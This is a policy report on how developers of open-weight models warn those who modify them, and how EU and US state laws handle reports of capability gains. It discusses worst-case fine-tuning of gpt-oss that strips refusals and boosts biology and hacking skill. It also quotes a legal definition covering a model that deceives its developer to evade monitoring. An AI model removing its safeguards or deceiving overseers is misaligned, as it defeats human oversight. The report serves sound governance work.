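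OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below High. The company also judged that the release would add only a little to what people could already do with other open-weight models. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

A later modifier could improve on OpenAI's attempt, because OpenAI used small training sets and only a basic browser and terminal as tools. SecureBio, METR (a non-profit that evaluates advanced models) and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method as outsiders. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. It declined to use a stronger scaffold in every test because it expected little extra gain, although scaffolds are one of the cheapest ways for a modifier to improve a model. The comparison with the Chinese models is biased the other way, making OpenAI's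 model look worse relative to them. OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so their own worst case is probably higher than the study suggests.

There is little sign that other developers do this routinely. Hadley noted a lack of published tests, and OpenAI's study seems to be an exception, at least for biology and hacking. One reason may be cost, since a small developer would struggle to imitate an attacker who can spend millions of dollars, and OpenAI used its own advanced training software.

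### What the model card told modifiers

Most people who build on gpt-oss would look for advice in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The card says they may need extra safeguards to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. It advises against showing users the model's raw reasoning unfiltered, because that text can break OpenAI's safety policies. It also reports that gpt-oss is worse than the closed o4-mini at following a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them, and that developers can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist such attempts.

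All of this concerns safeguards. On capability gains, the card gives test results and says these are probably lower bounds, since better scaffolds or elicitation could raise them substantially. It leaves modifiers to work out what that means for the changes they plan.

Modifiers could easily draw the wrong conclusion from OpenAI's study. A security company might read that OpenAI's hacking training achieved almost nothing and assume that its own would be equally harmless. But OpenAI's data consisted of competition puzzles, many on cryptography and none on previously unknown flaws in real software, so the study did not test the effect of training a model on such flaws.

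The study's list of limitations would make a better warning than its headline result. More varied data, more elaborate scaffolds and specialist software might all make the model more capable. Further training on the hazardous documents that OpenAI filtered out might too, though it may bring no quick gain. The study found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the material from several biology datasets for gpt-oss and o4-mini had the full amount. In a warning to modifiers, the developer would list these untested changes and ask anyone who makes one to test the result.

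### What EU law requires developers to document

Under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must prepare documentation, keep it up to date and give it to companies that intend to integrate the model into an AI system. The text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires the documentation to give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers can still protect their trade secrets.

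The duty does not cover every modifier. A company that fine-tunes a model and builds it into hospital software can claim the documentation because it is integrating the model into a system. As the article is worded, someone who fine-tunes the same model and only uploads the new weights to a hub cannot claim it.

A larger gap comes from an exemption for open-source models. Except for systemic-risk models, the duty does not apply if the developer uses a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. Modifiers of smaller open-weight models therefore have no right to documentation, even though the developers of those models cannot see what happens after release.

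gpt-oss probably falls within the exemption. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per processor, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If OpenAI's separate usage policy does not disqualify the licence, the company published its test results without owing modifiers any documentation under this article.

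Where the duty does apply, the minimum information it requires does not cover fine-tuning, dangerous skills or how the model behaves once its refusals are gone. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and training data, among other items. A regulator could argue that a developer who knows that light fine-tuning makes its model dangerous has not given a good understanding of the model's limitations until it discloses this. That argument is plausible because the annex sets only a minimum, but a developer who reads the list literally would not conclude that it had to disclose the risk.

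The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, turns these requirements into a template. Its *Model Documentation Form* shows whether each entry is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Those companies receive the names of any earlier models the provider built this one from, the acceptable use policy, the intended or restricted uses, and the types of system the model suits or should not be used in. A developer could use the entry on restricted uses to warn against a kind of fine-tuning, but the form does not require this.

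The form also withholds training compute from companies that build on the model. Only the AI Office and national authorities can get the figure, and only on request, yet modifiers need it to apply the EU's one-third criterion. A modifier of gpt-oss can estimate the threshold at about 10²⁴ FLOP from the processor-hours OpenAI published, but could not do so from the completed form alone. Article 53(1)(a) similarly puts evaluation results in the technical documentation that providers give the authorities on request.

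The Code applies only to companies that sign it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI as signatories, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which all publish widely used open-weight models. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories with systemic-risk models promise to publish summaries of their safety reports "as necessary". Modifiers might learn something useful from those summaries, though that wording allows signatories to publish little.

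### Safe operating limits

Williams and colleagues propose going further than EU law. Original developers would have to make information about a model's capabilities and limitations readily available and set out "safe parameters" in licences and agreements, supported by model cards. These parameters would identify changes likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and show where the buffers in the developer's safety case end.

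A limit of this kind is reliable only as far as testing supports it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could reasonably have said that its conclusions held for further training on public biology datasets and competition puzzles, with a simple browser or terminal. It could not have said the same for complex scaffolds or data on real software flaws. A limit based on compute alone would be easier to state. Williams and colleagues give the example of stopping or checking any fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original compute. But changes that use little compute can produce large gains, so developers would need to describe the data and tools as well.

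Putting the limits in a licence makes them enforceable, at least in principle. Williams and colleagues add that a contract could make the modifier liable for resulting fines. In the EU, however, an open-weight developer that forbids some modifications might lose the Article 53 exemption, which requires a licence that allows modification. It would then have to provide more documentation as a result of trying to warn modifiers. It could avoid this by putting the limits in the model card as advice, but modifiers would not have to follow them.

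Modifiers could check whether they are within the limits by running the tests the developer recommends. Only some of OpenAI's tests for gpt-oss would suit this purpose. The Cybench hacking test is public, as is ProtocolQA, the source of OpenAI's questions on published procedures. But OpenAI wrote its questions on unwritten know-how with a contractor and never published them. Williams and colleagues also want developers to label versions clearly, so that everyone knows which version a result or warning concerns.

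Lastly, Williams and colleagues advise developers to notify modifiers, "wherever possible", if a change appears to have raised risk. This notice concerns one modified model, whereas everything else in their list is general information. A provider of hosted fine-tuning could send one after testing a customer's model. It would help a company that had weakened its model's refusals without noticing. But a customer who was trying to build a weapon would learn from the same notice that the training had worked. If the data or the customer's behaviour suggests malice, the provider should instead close the account or report the modification to the regulator. The provider should notify only modifiers whose purpose looks legitimate, and it will sometimes misjudge this.

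### Warning without instructing

A developer that announces which data made its model better at handling pathogens also tells attackers what data to collect. OpenAI considered this problem, published only general descriptions of its methods, such as reinforcement learning with a browser, and kept the fine-tuned models private. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* argues that, at this level of detail, the benefits of openness outweigh the help to attackers.

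That judgement is easier to accept because the findings were unsurprising. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, which any competent attacker would try first. The warnings that modifiers need most are also the most useful to attackers. If OpenAI had discovered that a small, cheap dataset produced a large gain, even an outline might have been dangerous.

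Developers could give different readers different amounts of detail, known as tiered disclosure. OpenAI did something similar when it gave its three outside reviewers unpublished details of its datasets, methods and scaffolds. Under a permanent arrangement, the public might learn only the conclusion and the field concerned. Modifiers who identified themselves and had a good reason to work in that field could also get the recommended tests, but only evaluators and the government would get the method. Someone would have to vet the modifiers, individuals and small firms would find it hardest to qualify, and details could leak.

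A safer option is to name the dangerous field and leave out the method. For example, a model card could state that training on infectious-disease research may make the model better at handling pathogens, and that anyone who does this should test the modified model before release. This could alert a hospital software company that had never considered the risk, but it would give almost no help to someone seeking a biological weapon, who would already have considered it.

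The main weakness of warnings like this is that they are vague. The hospital company would not know whether 500 papers on influenza were enough to matter, and if every card carried the same sentence, people would stop reading it. A recommended test with a reporting score would solve this, since the company could ignore the method and check the outcome. But attackers can use a public test as training material, as OpenAI did in its simulated attack by training gpt-oss on several public biology benchmarks. This is another reason to have a public body run the tests for the most dangerous skills and return only the score.

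### Finding the people to warn

A hosting provider can write to every customer who has fine-tuned a model, but an open-weight developer has no complete list of modifiers because anyone can download the weights and pass them on. It could ask for an email address before each download, but people could give false ones or get the model elsewhere.

Model hubs are better placed to pass on warnings. Many modified models on Hugging Face name the model they came from, so a hub could show a developer's warning on the original's page and on the page of every declared descendant. It could also message the accounts that published those descendants. One notice would then reach later modifiers who have never dealt with the original developer. Williams and colleagues mention that governments could encourage hubs to adopt guidance for modifiers, but leave the details to others.

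Hub notices would miss private copies, models on other sites and derivatives that do not declare their origin. A distilled model could inherit a dangerous skill without being listed as a derivative of the original. People who conceal a model's origin are also the least likely to act on a warning. Reaching honest modifiers would depend on accurate records, so hubs have a practical reason to require publishers to name the parent model and its version.

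The warning also has to reach users after each further modification. If a company merges two models and publishes the result with a new card, the next user may not see the warnings for either original. The EU form's entry for earlier models would let that user trace the originals, if the company fills in the form. A simple rule would require anyone who publishes a modified model to pass on the warnings that came with it and say whether they still apply.

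### Warnings after release

Some risks become known only after a model is public, such as when a researcher finds a better training method or a modifier reports an unexpected gain in capability. The developer of a hosted model can change the service the same day, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can neither add protections to open weights after release nor revoke access to them. A warning issued after release may also alert attackers to the opportunity.

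This is a strong argument for testing before release, while the developer can still withhold the weights, filter more of the training data or offer only hosted access. Late warnings remain useful because people can act on them without recalling any copies. Modifiers who have not yet published their version can test it first, and those who host one can restrict access. Hubs can stop distributing an affected version, which would at least make it harder to find. Companies that run the model can add filters, and the developer can change its next release.

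If the new finding would help attackers and few of them are likely to know it already, the developer should first tell the government and the hubs in confidence, then publish a warning that names only the field and the affected versions. If the method is already circulating, delay protects nobody, so a fuller warning makes sense.

Developers should also revisit the warnings they gave at release, because the evidence behind them quickly becomes outdated. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking both appeared while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss, too late for SecureBio's comparison. They supported the case for release by making gpt-oss look less exceptional. But *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* also cautions that a series of open releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach dangerous levels without any one of them standing out. It expects that even small open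 models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. Someone who fine-tunes gpt-oss today with newer methods and data therefore can't rely much on a result from August 2025. A developer could set a review date for each warning and repeat its worst-case test when a new technique makes fine-tuning much more effective.

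## What AI laws already require to be reported

Laws in the EU, California, New York and Illinois require some AI developers to report to the authorities. None plainly requires those who modify a model to tell anyone that it has gained a dangerous capability. The EU's AI Act normally covers modifiers only if they use a great deal of computation. The three state laws cover very few modifiers, if any, and most of the reports they require concern incidents, not capabilities.

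### Modifiers who become providers in the EU

Suppose a company modifies a systemic-risk model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Under the one-third criterion, the company would normally become a provider if the modification used more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $35 million at the processor speed and price used earlier for the biology model. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines then presume that the modified model also has systemic risk, so the company must notify the Commission under Article 52 of the Act and take on the duties in Articles 53 and 55.

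A provider has to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once its model meets the compute threshold for systemic risk or it becomes clear that the model will. A company planning a $35 million training run knows roughly how much computation it will use, so its two weeks could start before training has finished and anyone has tested the model. The Commission would learn that a powerful model was coming, but not whether it had gained a dangerous skill.

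According to the European Commission, the provider can use the same notice to argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission may learn about a model's capabilities this way, but only from providers trying to show that those capabilities are limited. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider can't postpone them by objecting.

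Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model with standardised methods and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the model against theft. The testing might well reveal a capability gain, but Article 55 requires the provider to report only serious incidents, "without undue delay", to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

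The safety chapter of the Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report on an incident, counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Signatories also give the AI Office a safety report on each systemic-risk model and promise to update it if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training or access to new tools.

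A modifier that had become a provider and signed the Code would have to tell the AI Office about a marked capability gain. This is the closest existing equivalent to an upward report, but it applies only if the company spends tens of millions of dollars on a modification and then chooses to sign the Code.

Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only their own changes and the new training data. If the original developer has published little, the AI Office could receive a good account of the fine-tuning but lack the baseline it needs to judge the effect.

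Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers who break these rules. Article 101 of the Act caps the fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that heavily modifies one of these older models today would probably have to comply at once because its version is new, even though the original developer has ten months left.

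### The gap below the EU criterion

Most modifiers use far less computation. Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that these modifiers' models comply, and reads them as implying that the original provider must. Yet the Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything. The provider's duties last for the model's life cycle, and signatories of the Code promise to keep their documentation up to date, so a provider may have to document changes it does not know about.

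The company that spent $170,000 training a model on hazardous biology data used 1/200 of the computation set by the one-third criterion. On Orrick's reading, the original provider would normally stay responsible for the modified model. Because the original is a systemic-risk model, its provider must also keep assessing the risks, so it would be important for the provider to know about a version trained on pathogen data. But the company that trained that version could publish it without notifying anyone.

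Orrick's reading is open to dispute, and the firm calls it only an implicit suggestion. The original provider could argue that it is responsible only for the model it released, because it neither made the modified version nor put it on the market under its own name. That would leave nobody responsible for the change. Orrick warns that failing to update the documentation could undermine the Act's transparency aims, because fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks.

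Orrick also mentions an exception from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. If the modifier puts the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark, responsibility would pass to the modifier. Most modified models on a hub appear under the modifier's account name, so a literal reading could turn thousands of hobbyists and small companies into providers, at least if their uploads count as commercial activity. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, original providers and modifiers can each claim that the other is responsible.

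According to Orrick, the guidelines do not specify whether a company's repeated modifications of the same model count together towards the one-third criterion. Orrick advises modifiers to keep a running total because the Act counts cumulative training computation in other contexts. If modifications do count together, a security company that retrains its model every month could become a provider without ever doing a large training run.

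### Contracts in place of a legal duty

The Act does not give original providers a right to this information, so Orrick recommends that they get it by contract. A licence could require customers to report modifications promptly, supply the documentation the provider needs, allow audits and pay the cost of updating regulatory filings. It could also limit the kinds of fine-tuning they may do and make them cover any fine the provider receives because of their breach. To avoid arguments about the own-name exception, it could state that anyone who releases a modified version under their own name becomes its provider.

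A clause like this would require reports to the original provider without new legislation, and it could cover every modification, however little computation it used. But no regulator would receive the report directly, and the provider would have little reason to pass on bad news about a model it may be responsible for. Orrick's list is meant to keep providers compliant, so it covers information about changes, not tests for dangerous skills. A provider that wanted to learn about capability gains would have to add a testing requirement.

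Such clauses suit hosted models and commercial licences, where the provider knows its customers. They are riskier for open-weight developers, who could lose the Act's open-source exemptions by restricting modification. The guidelines allow specific safety terms that reasonably restrict use in fields where it would pose a significant risk to the public, but Orrick notes that nobody has defined which terms qualify. A clause requiring every modifier to report probably wouldn't qualify, because it adds a general duty and doesn't restrict a dangerous use. A requirement limited to people who train the model on pathogen data would have a better chance.

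The developer of an open-weight systemic-risk model has no exemption to lose, so it could add a reporting clause more freely. Its main difficulty would be finding modifiers who ignored the clause.

### Changes to high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, the finished products that companies build around models. *High-risk* systems include those used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and some medical devices. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that someone can become the provider of a high-risk system by making a substantial modification to it, or by giving an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The new provider then has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most of these rules will not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

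A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. CERRE gives the example of adding tools that let a system act more autonomously. The rules for high-risk systems can therefore cover a new tool or scaffold, which a threshold based on training computation would miss.

However, these rules depend mainly on what the system is for. In another of CERRE's examples, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by using a general-purpose chatbot to filter job applicants, even though it makes no technical change to the chatbot. A security company whose fine-tuned model finds twice as many software flaws would normally fall outside these rules, because finding flaws for clients is not in itself a high-risk use. CERRE adds that general-purpose systems usually have no original assessment to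 compare a modified version with. Regulators would need to create that baseline before extending the rules to dangerous capabilities.

### Fine-tuning under the US state laws

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first US law on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. So does Illinois's Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

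All three laws apply to "frontier developers", who train foundation models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", whether that model is the developer's own or somebody else's. SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning another company's model, unlike SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed.

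It is unclear whether a developer who modifies a model must count the computation the original developer used. Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes the weights, and another fine-tunes it with 10²³. If the second company must count the first company's operations, it becomes a frontier developer by spending about $170,000. If it counts only its own, it has used a thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

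The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), supports counting only the computation a company uses itself. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to meet the threshold. The California legislature also wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is almost identical. On this reading, a company modifying a model would need to spend about $170 million on computation before either law covered it.

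A model could therefore count as a frontier model even though no company counts as its frontier developer. If one company trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and another fine-tuned it with 3 × 10²⁵, the modified model's total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. Neither company would have used more than 10²⁶ itself, so neither would have to report anything.

Illinois leaves slightly more room to count the original developer's computation. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text as one chamber passed it) covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and omits the phrase about what that person has used. A regulator could therefore argue that fine-tuning a model already above 10²⁶ operations is enough, though the more natural reading is that the person's own training must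 meet the threshold.

Lawyers describe the scope of these laws differently. Glassman's *California’s SB 53* describes the California law as targeting any company with revenue above $500 million that "trains, fine-tunes, or deploys" a frontier model. The statute's definition does not support this, because it depends on how much computation a company used for training, and deploying someone else's model uses none. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the New York law a narrower scope, under which companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. That list does not settle whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model counts as one.

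An earlier New York State Senate version of the bill counted any model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, however little computation the distillation took. Most of the duties, though, would have applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million training frontier models. The current law has no rule on distillation, so someone who trains a small model on a frontier model's answers would probably count only their own computation.

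### Incidents without capability gains

The three laws share a definition of the "critical safety incident" that frontier developers must report. It covers four events:

- Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
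- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

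A capability gain is not one of the four events. Deception is the only one that requires no harm, and it concerns what a model does, not what it can do. If a covered company fine-tuned a model and found that it could now help a novice make a pathogen, the company would not have to report an incident until someone was hurt. The California legislature's findings describe incident reports as a way to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge", but the duty starts only after something has gone wrong.

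The original developer might have to report harm that a modified copy causes. In all three laws, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify, so a catastrophic risk could include foreseeable misuse of modified copies. If terrorists used a modified copy in an attack, the original developer would arguably have to report it once it found out. The modifier would have no duty to report the danger, even if it had known for months, unless it was itself a frontier developer. New York's law expressly leaves large developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

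Modifiers can report voluntarily, because each state must set up a channel for the public to report critical safety incidents. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. The channel was not designed for reports of capability gains. California and Illinois also encourage frontier developers to report incidents involving less powerful foundation models.

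### Reports on modified versions

Another duty in the state laws comes closer to reporting capability. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Smaller frontier developers need to report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results.

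The phrase "an existing frontier model" does not limit this duty to the developer's own models. A company that already counts as a large frontier developer because of its own training would seem to have to publish a risk summary if it fine-tuned and released a rival's open-weight frontier model. If the fine-tuning added a dangerous skill, the summary should mention it. This is the clearest case in the state laws of a duty to disclose a capability gain in another company's model, and it applies to only a handful of very large companies.

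Large developers also have considerable control over what they disclose. Each one describes in its own safety framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Developers can remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 notes that the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

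Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. If a company discovered that an unreleased model had gained a dangerous capability, the authorities could learn of it this way without any incident. The summaries are exempt from public records laws, which avoids some of the problems of publishing dangerous details. Lawmakers could use the same arrangement to get confidential reports from those who modify models.

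From January 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe any material departures from the law's transparency requirements. An auditor could therefore question a company's decision that a modified version did not need its own report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the requirement to publish a safety framework also starts in 2028, a year after the law takes effect.

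### Deadlines and penalties

California gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred, and they report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois also allows 72 hours, and requires developers to notify both the state emergency management agency and the attorney general. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

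These deadlines start with an event that someone can date, but a capability gain is harder to date because it might show up in a first weak test, in a stronger test a month later or in a customer's complaint. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would suit capability gains better than California's date of discovery, since a modifier could not put off its report indefinitely by waiting for certainty.

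All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A 2026 amendment cut New York's limits from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even if a court decided that fine-tuning another company's frontier model made a small start-up a frontier developer, the start-up's reporting duty would have little force without these penalties.

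All three states will let a frontier developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the state has designated the federal rule as equivalent or stricter. Illinois will also require the federal rule to include independent audits. These provisions concern incidents, so a matching federal rule would not by itself make capability gains reportable.

By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the terms "frontier model" and "frontier developer". It has to consider whether people can tell before they start training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Under the current wording, a company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model can't tell this in advance. The legislature also acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and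 require further legislation.

The table compares the four laws as they apply to someone who modifies another company's model.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Can it cover a modifier? | Yes, normally above one third of the original's compute | Probably only if the modifier itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Probably the same, but the wording is looser |
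| Must the modifier report a capability gain? | Not under the Act itself; providers of systemic-risk models who sign the Code must update their safety reports | Not as an incident; large frontier developers summarise risk assessments | Same as California | Same as California |
| What else must a covered modifier report? | That its model is presumed to have systemic risk, and serious incidents | Critical safety incidents, and basic facts about a substantially modified model | Same as California | Same as California |
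| Who receives incident reports? | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | Two weeks for the systemic-risk notice; "without undue delay" for incidents, or 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
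| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
| Must the modifier tell the original developer? | No | No | No | No |

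## Comparable duties in software, chemicals, medicines and aviation

None of the four AI laws requires a modifier to tell the original developer about a capability gain, but older laws in other industries impose similar duties. The closest examples are in software and chemicals, where a company that finds a danger in something it bought or built on must tell the supplier.

| Duty | Who tells whom | Trigger | Deadline |
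|---|---|---|---|
| Component report, Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer tells whoever makes or maintains the component | Any vulnerability it identifies in the component | On identifying it, from December 2027 |
| Report to authorities, Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer tells a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | A flaw that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller notice |
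| Hazard information, REACH | A buyer tells its supplier | New information about a hazard | None stated |
| Use report, REACH | A user tells the European Chemicals Agency | A use outside the conditions that the supplier assessed | Before the use starts or continues |
| Suspicious transaction, Explosives Precursors Regulation | A seller or online marketplace tells a national contact point | Reasonable grounds to suspect bomb-making | 24 hours |
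| Medicine variation | The company that holds the licence tells the regulator | A change to an approved medicine | Notice for minor changes, approval first for major ones |
| Supplemental type certificate | Whoever modifies a certified aircraft applies to the regulator | A major modification | Approval first |

### Flaws in software components

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. Most of these products contain components that somebody else wrote. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the person or organisation that maintains the component and share any fix it has written. For example, a router company that finds a vulnerability in a free encryption library will have to tell the library's volunteer maintainers.

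The duty to notify authorities has a much higher threshold, covering only severe incidents and flaws that attackers are already using. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a previously unknown flaw need not be reported without evidence of malicious exploitation. An AI law could similarly split reports between hosting providers and authorities, but it would need a different threshold, because a modifier that waited for attackers to use the new capability would be reporting an incident that had already happened.

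The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. Under the European Commission's guidance, according to Mondaq, a manufacturer is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty after a prompt initial assessment. The same rule would suit capability gains, since a modifier with an inconclusive first score would have time to repeat the test, provided it did so promptly.

Three other provisions address problems that a duty on modifiers would also face:

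- Notifying the authorities does not by itself increase the notifier's liability. This leaves a company liable for the flaw, and the wording does not cover reports to a component's maintainer.
- The national team that receives a notice can delay passing it on if the details are too sensitive. A report about pathogen skills would need the same treatment.
- If an outsider reports an exploited flaw, the national team must inform the manufacturer. A coordinator for AI reports could do the same for original developers.

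The component duty works because manufacturers can know what is in their products. The Act provides for a software bill of materials, a formal record of a product's components, and companies must be able to name their suppliers for ten years. Modifiers could keep a similar record of the models they started from, and most already know which model they downloaded.

Fine-tuning lacks the other conditions that support the reporting of software flaws. A maintainer can usually reproduce and repair a software flaw, and the manufacturer that reported it benefits from the repair. A capability gain is a matter of degree, and the developer of an open-weight model can't repair the modified copy. The modifier benefits little from reporting and may not consider the gain a fault. A security company, for example, wants its model to find more flaws.

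The Act also requires the manufacturer to deal with the vulnerability in its own product, even if the volunteers who maintained the library have abandoned it. A modifier could similarly have to control the risk from its own model, whether or not anyone answers its report.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, anyone who substantially modifies someone else's product and makes it available on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change alters its overall security. The affected part would be hard to identify in a fine-tuned model, because even a small add-on can change how the entire model behaves. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* concludes that the provisions on modifiers do not appear to apply until the rest of the Act does, in December 2027.

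Williams and colleagues note that products with digital elements include AI systems, so a company that sells its fine-tuned model as downloadable software may already have to report exploited flaws under the Act. Software that people use only through a browser is outside the Act, as is open-source software that nobody monetises, which would exclude many models on hubs. Even a company within the Act would not have to report that its model had become better at hacking, because a new skill is not a weakness in the product, which is how the Act defines a vulnerability.

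### Chemical hazards up and down the chain

REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, requires information to move both up and down the supply chain. A manufacturer or importer that registers a substance has to tell its customers how to use it safely. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, the registrant does this with an extended safety data sheet, whose "exposure scenarios" describe the necessary operating conditions and precautions.

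Suppose a supplier has assessed a solvent for brushing onto wood in a ventilated room, and a furniture maker wants to spray it. According to *Downstream Users*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, the furniture maker can ask the supplier to add spraying to its assessment, keep to the supplier's conditions, find a supplier whose assessment covers spraying, assess the use itself or stop using the solvent. If it makes its own assessment, Article 38, reproduced in *Obligation for downstream users to report information* (2015), requires it to report to the European Chemicals Agency before it starts or continues spraying.

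In chemicals law, the duty applies when a use departs from what the supplier assessed. An AI law could use the same trigger if original developers published safe operating limits, as Williams and colleagues propose, but developers publish little that resembles an exposure scenario. A furniture maker can check its spray gun against the data sheet to see whether the supplier assessed that use, whereas a hospital software company reading a model card usually finds nothing to compare its training data with.

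REACH also lets users seek wider limits. They have a right to tell the supplier about a use in writing so that it can become an identified use, according to reachonline.eu's *Downstream user chemical safety assessments*. The Chemical Industries Association, a British trade body, warns that suppliers who do not cover their customers' uses may lose contracts, which gives them a commercial reason to listen. The provider of a hosted model has the same reason, but a developer that gives its weights away loses no sale by ignoring a modifier's question.

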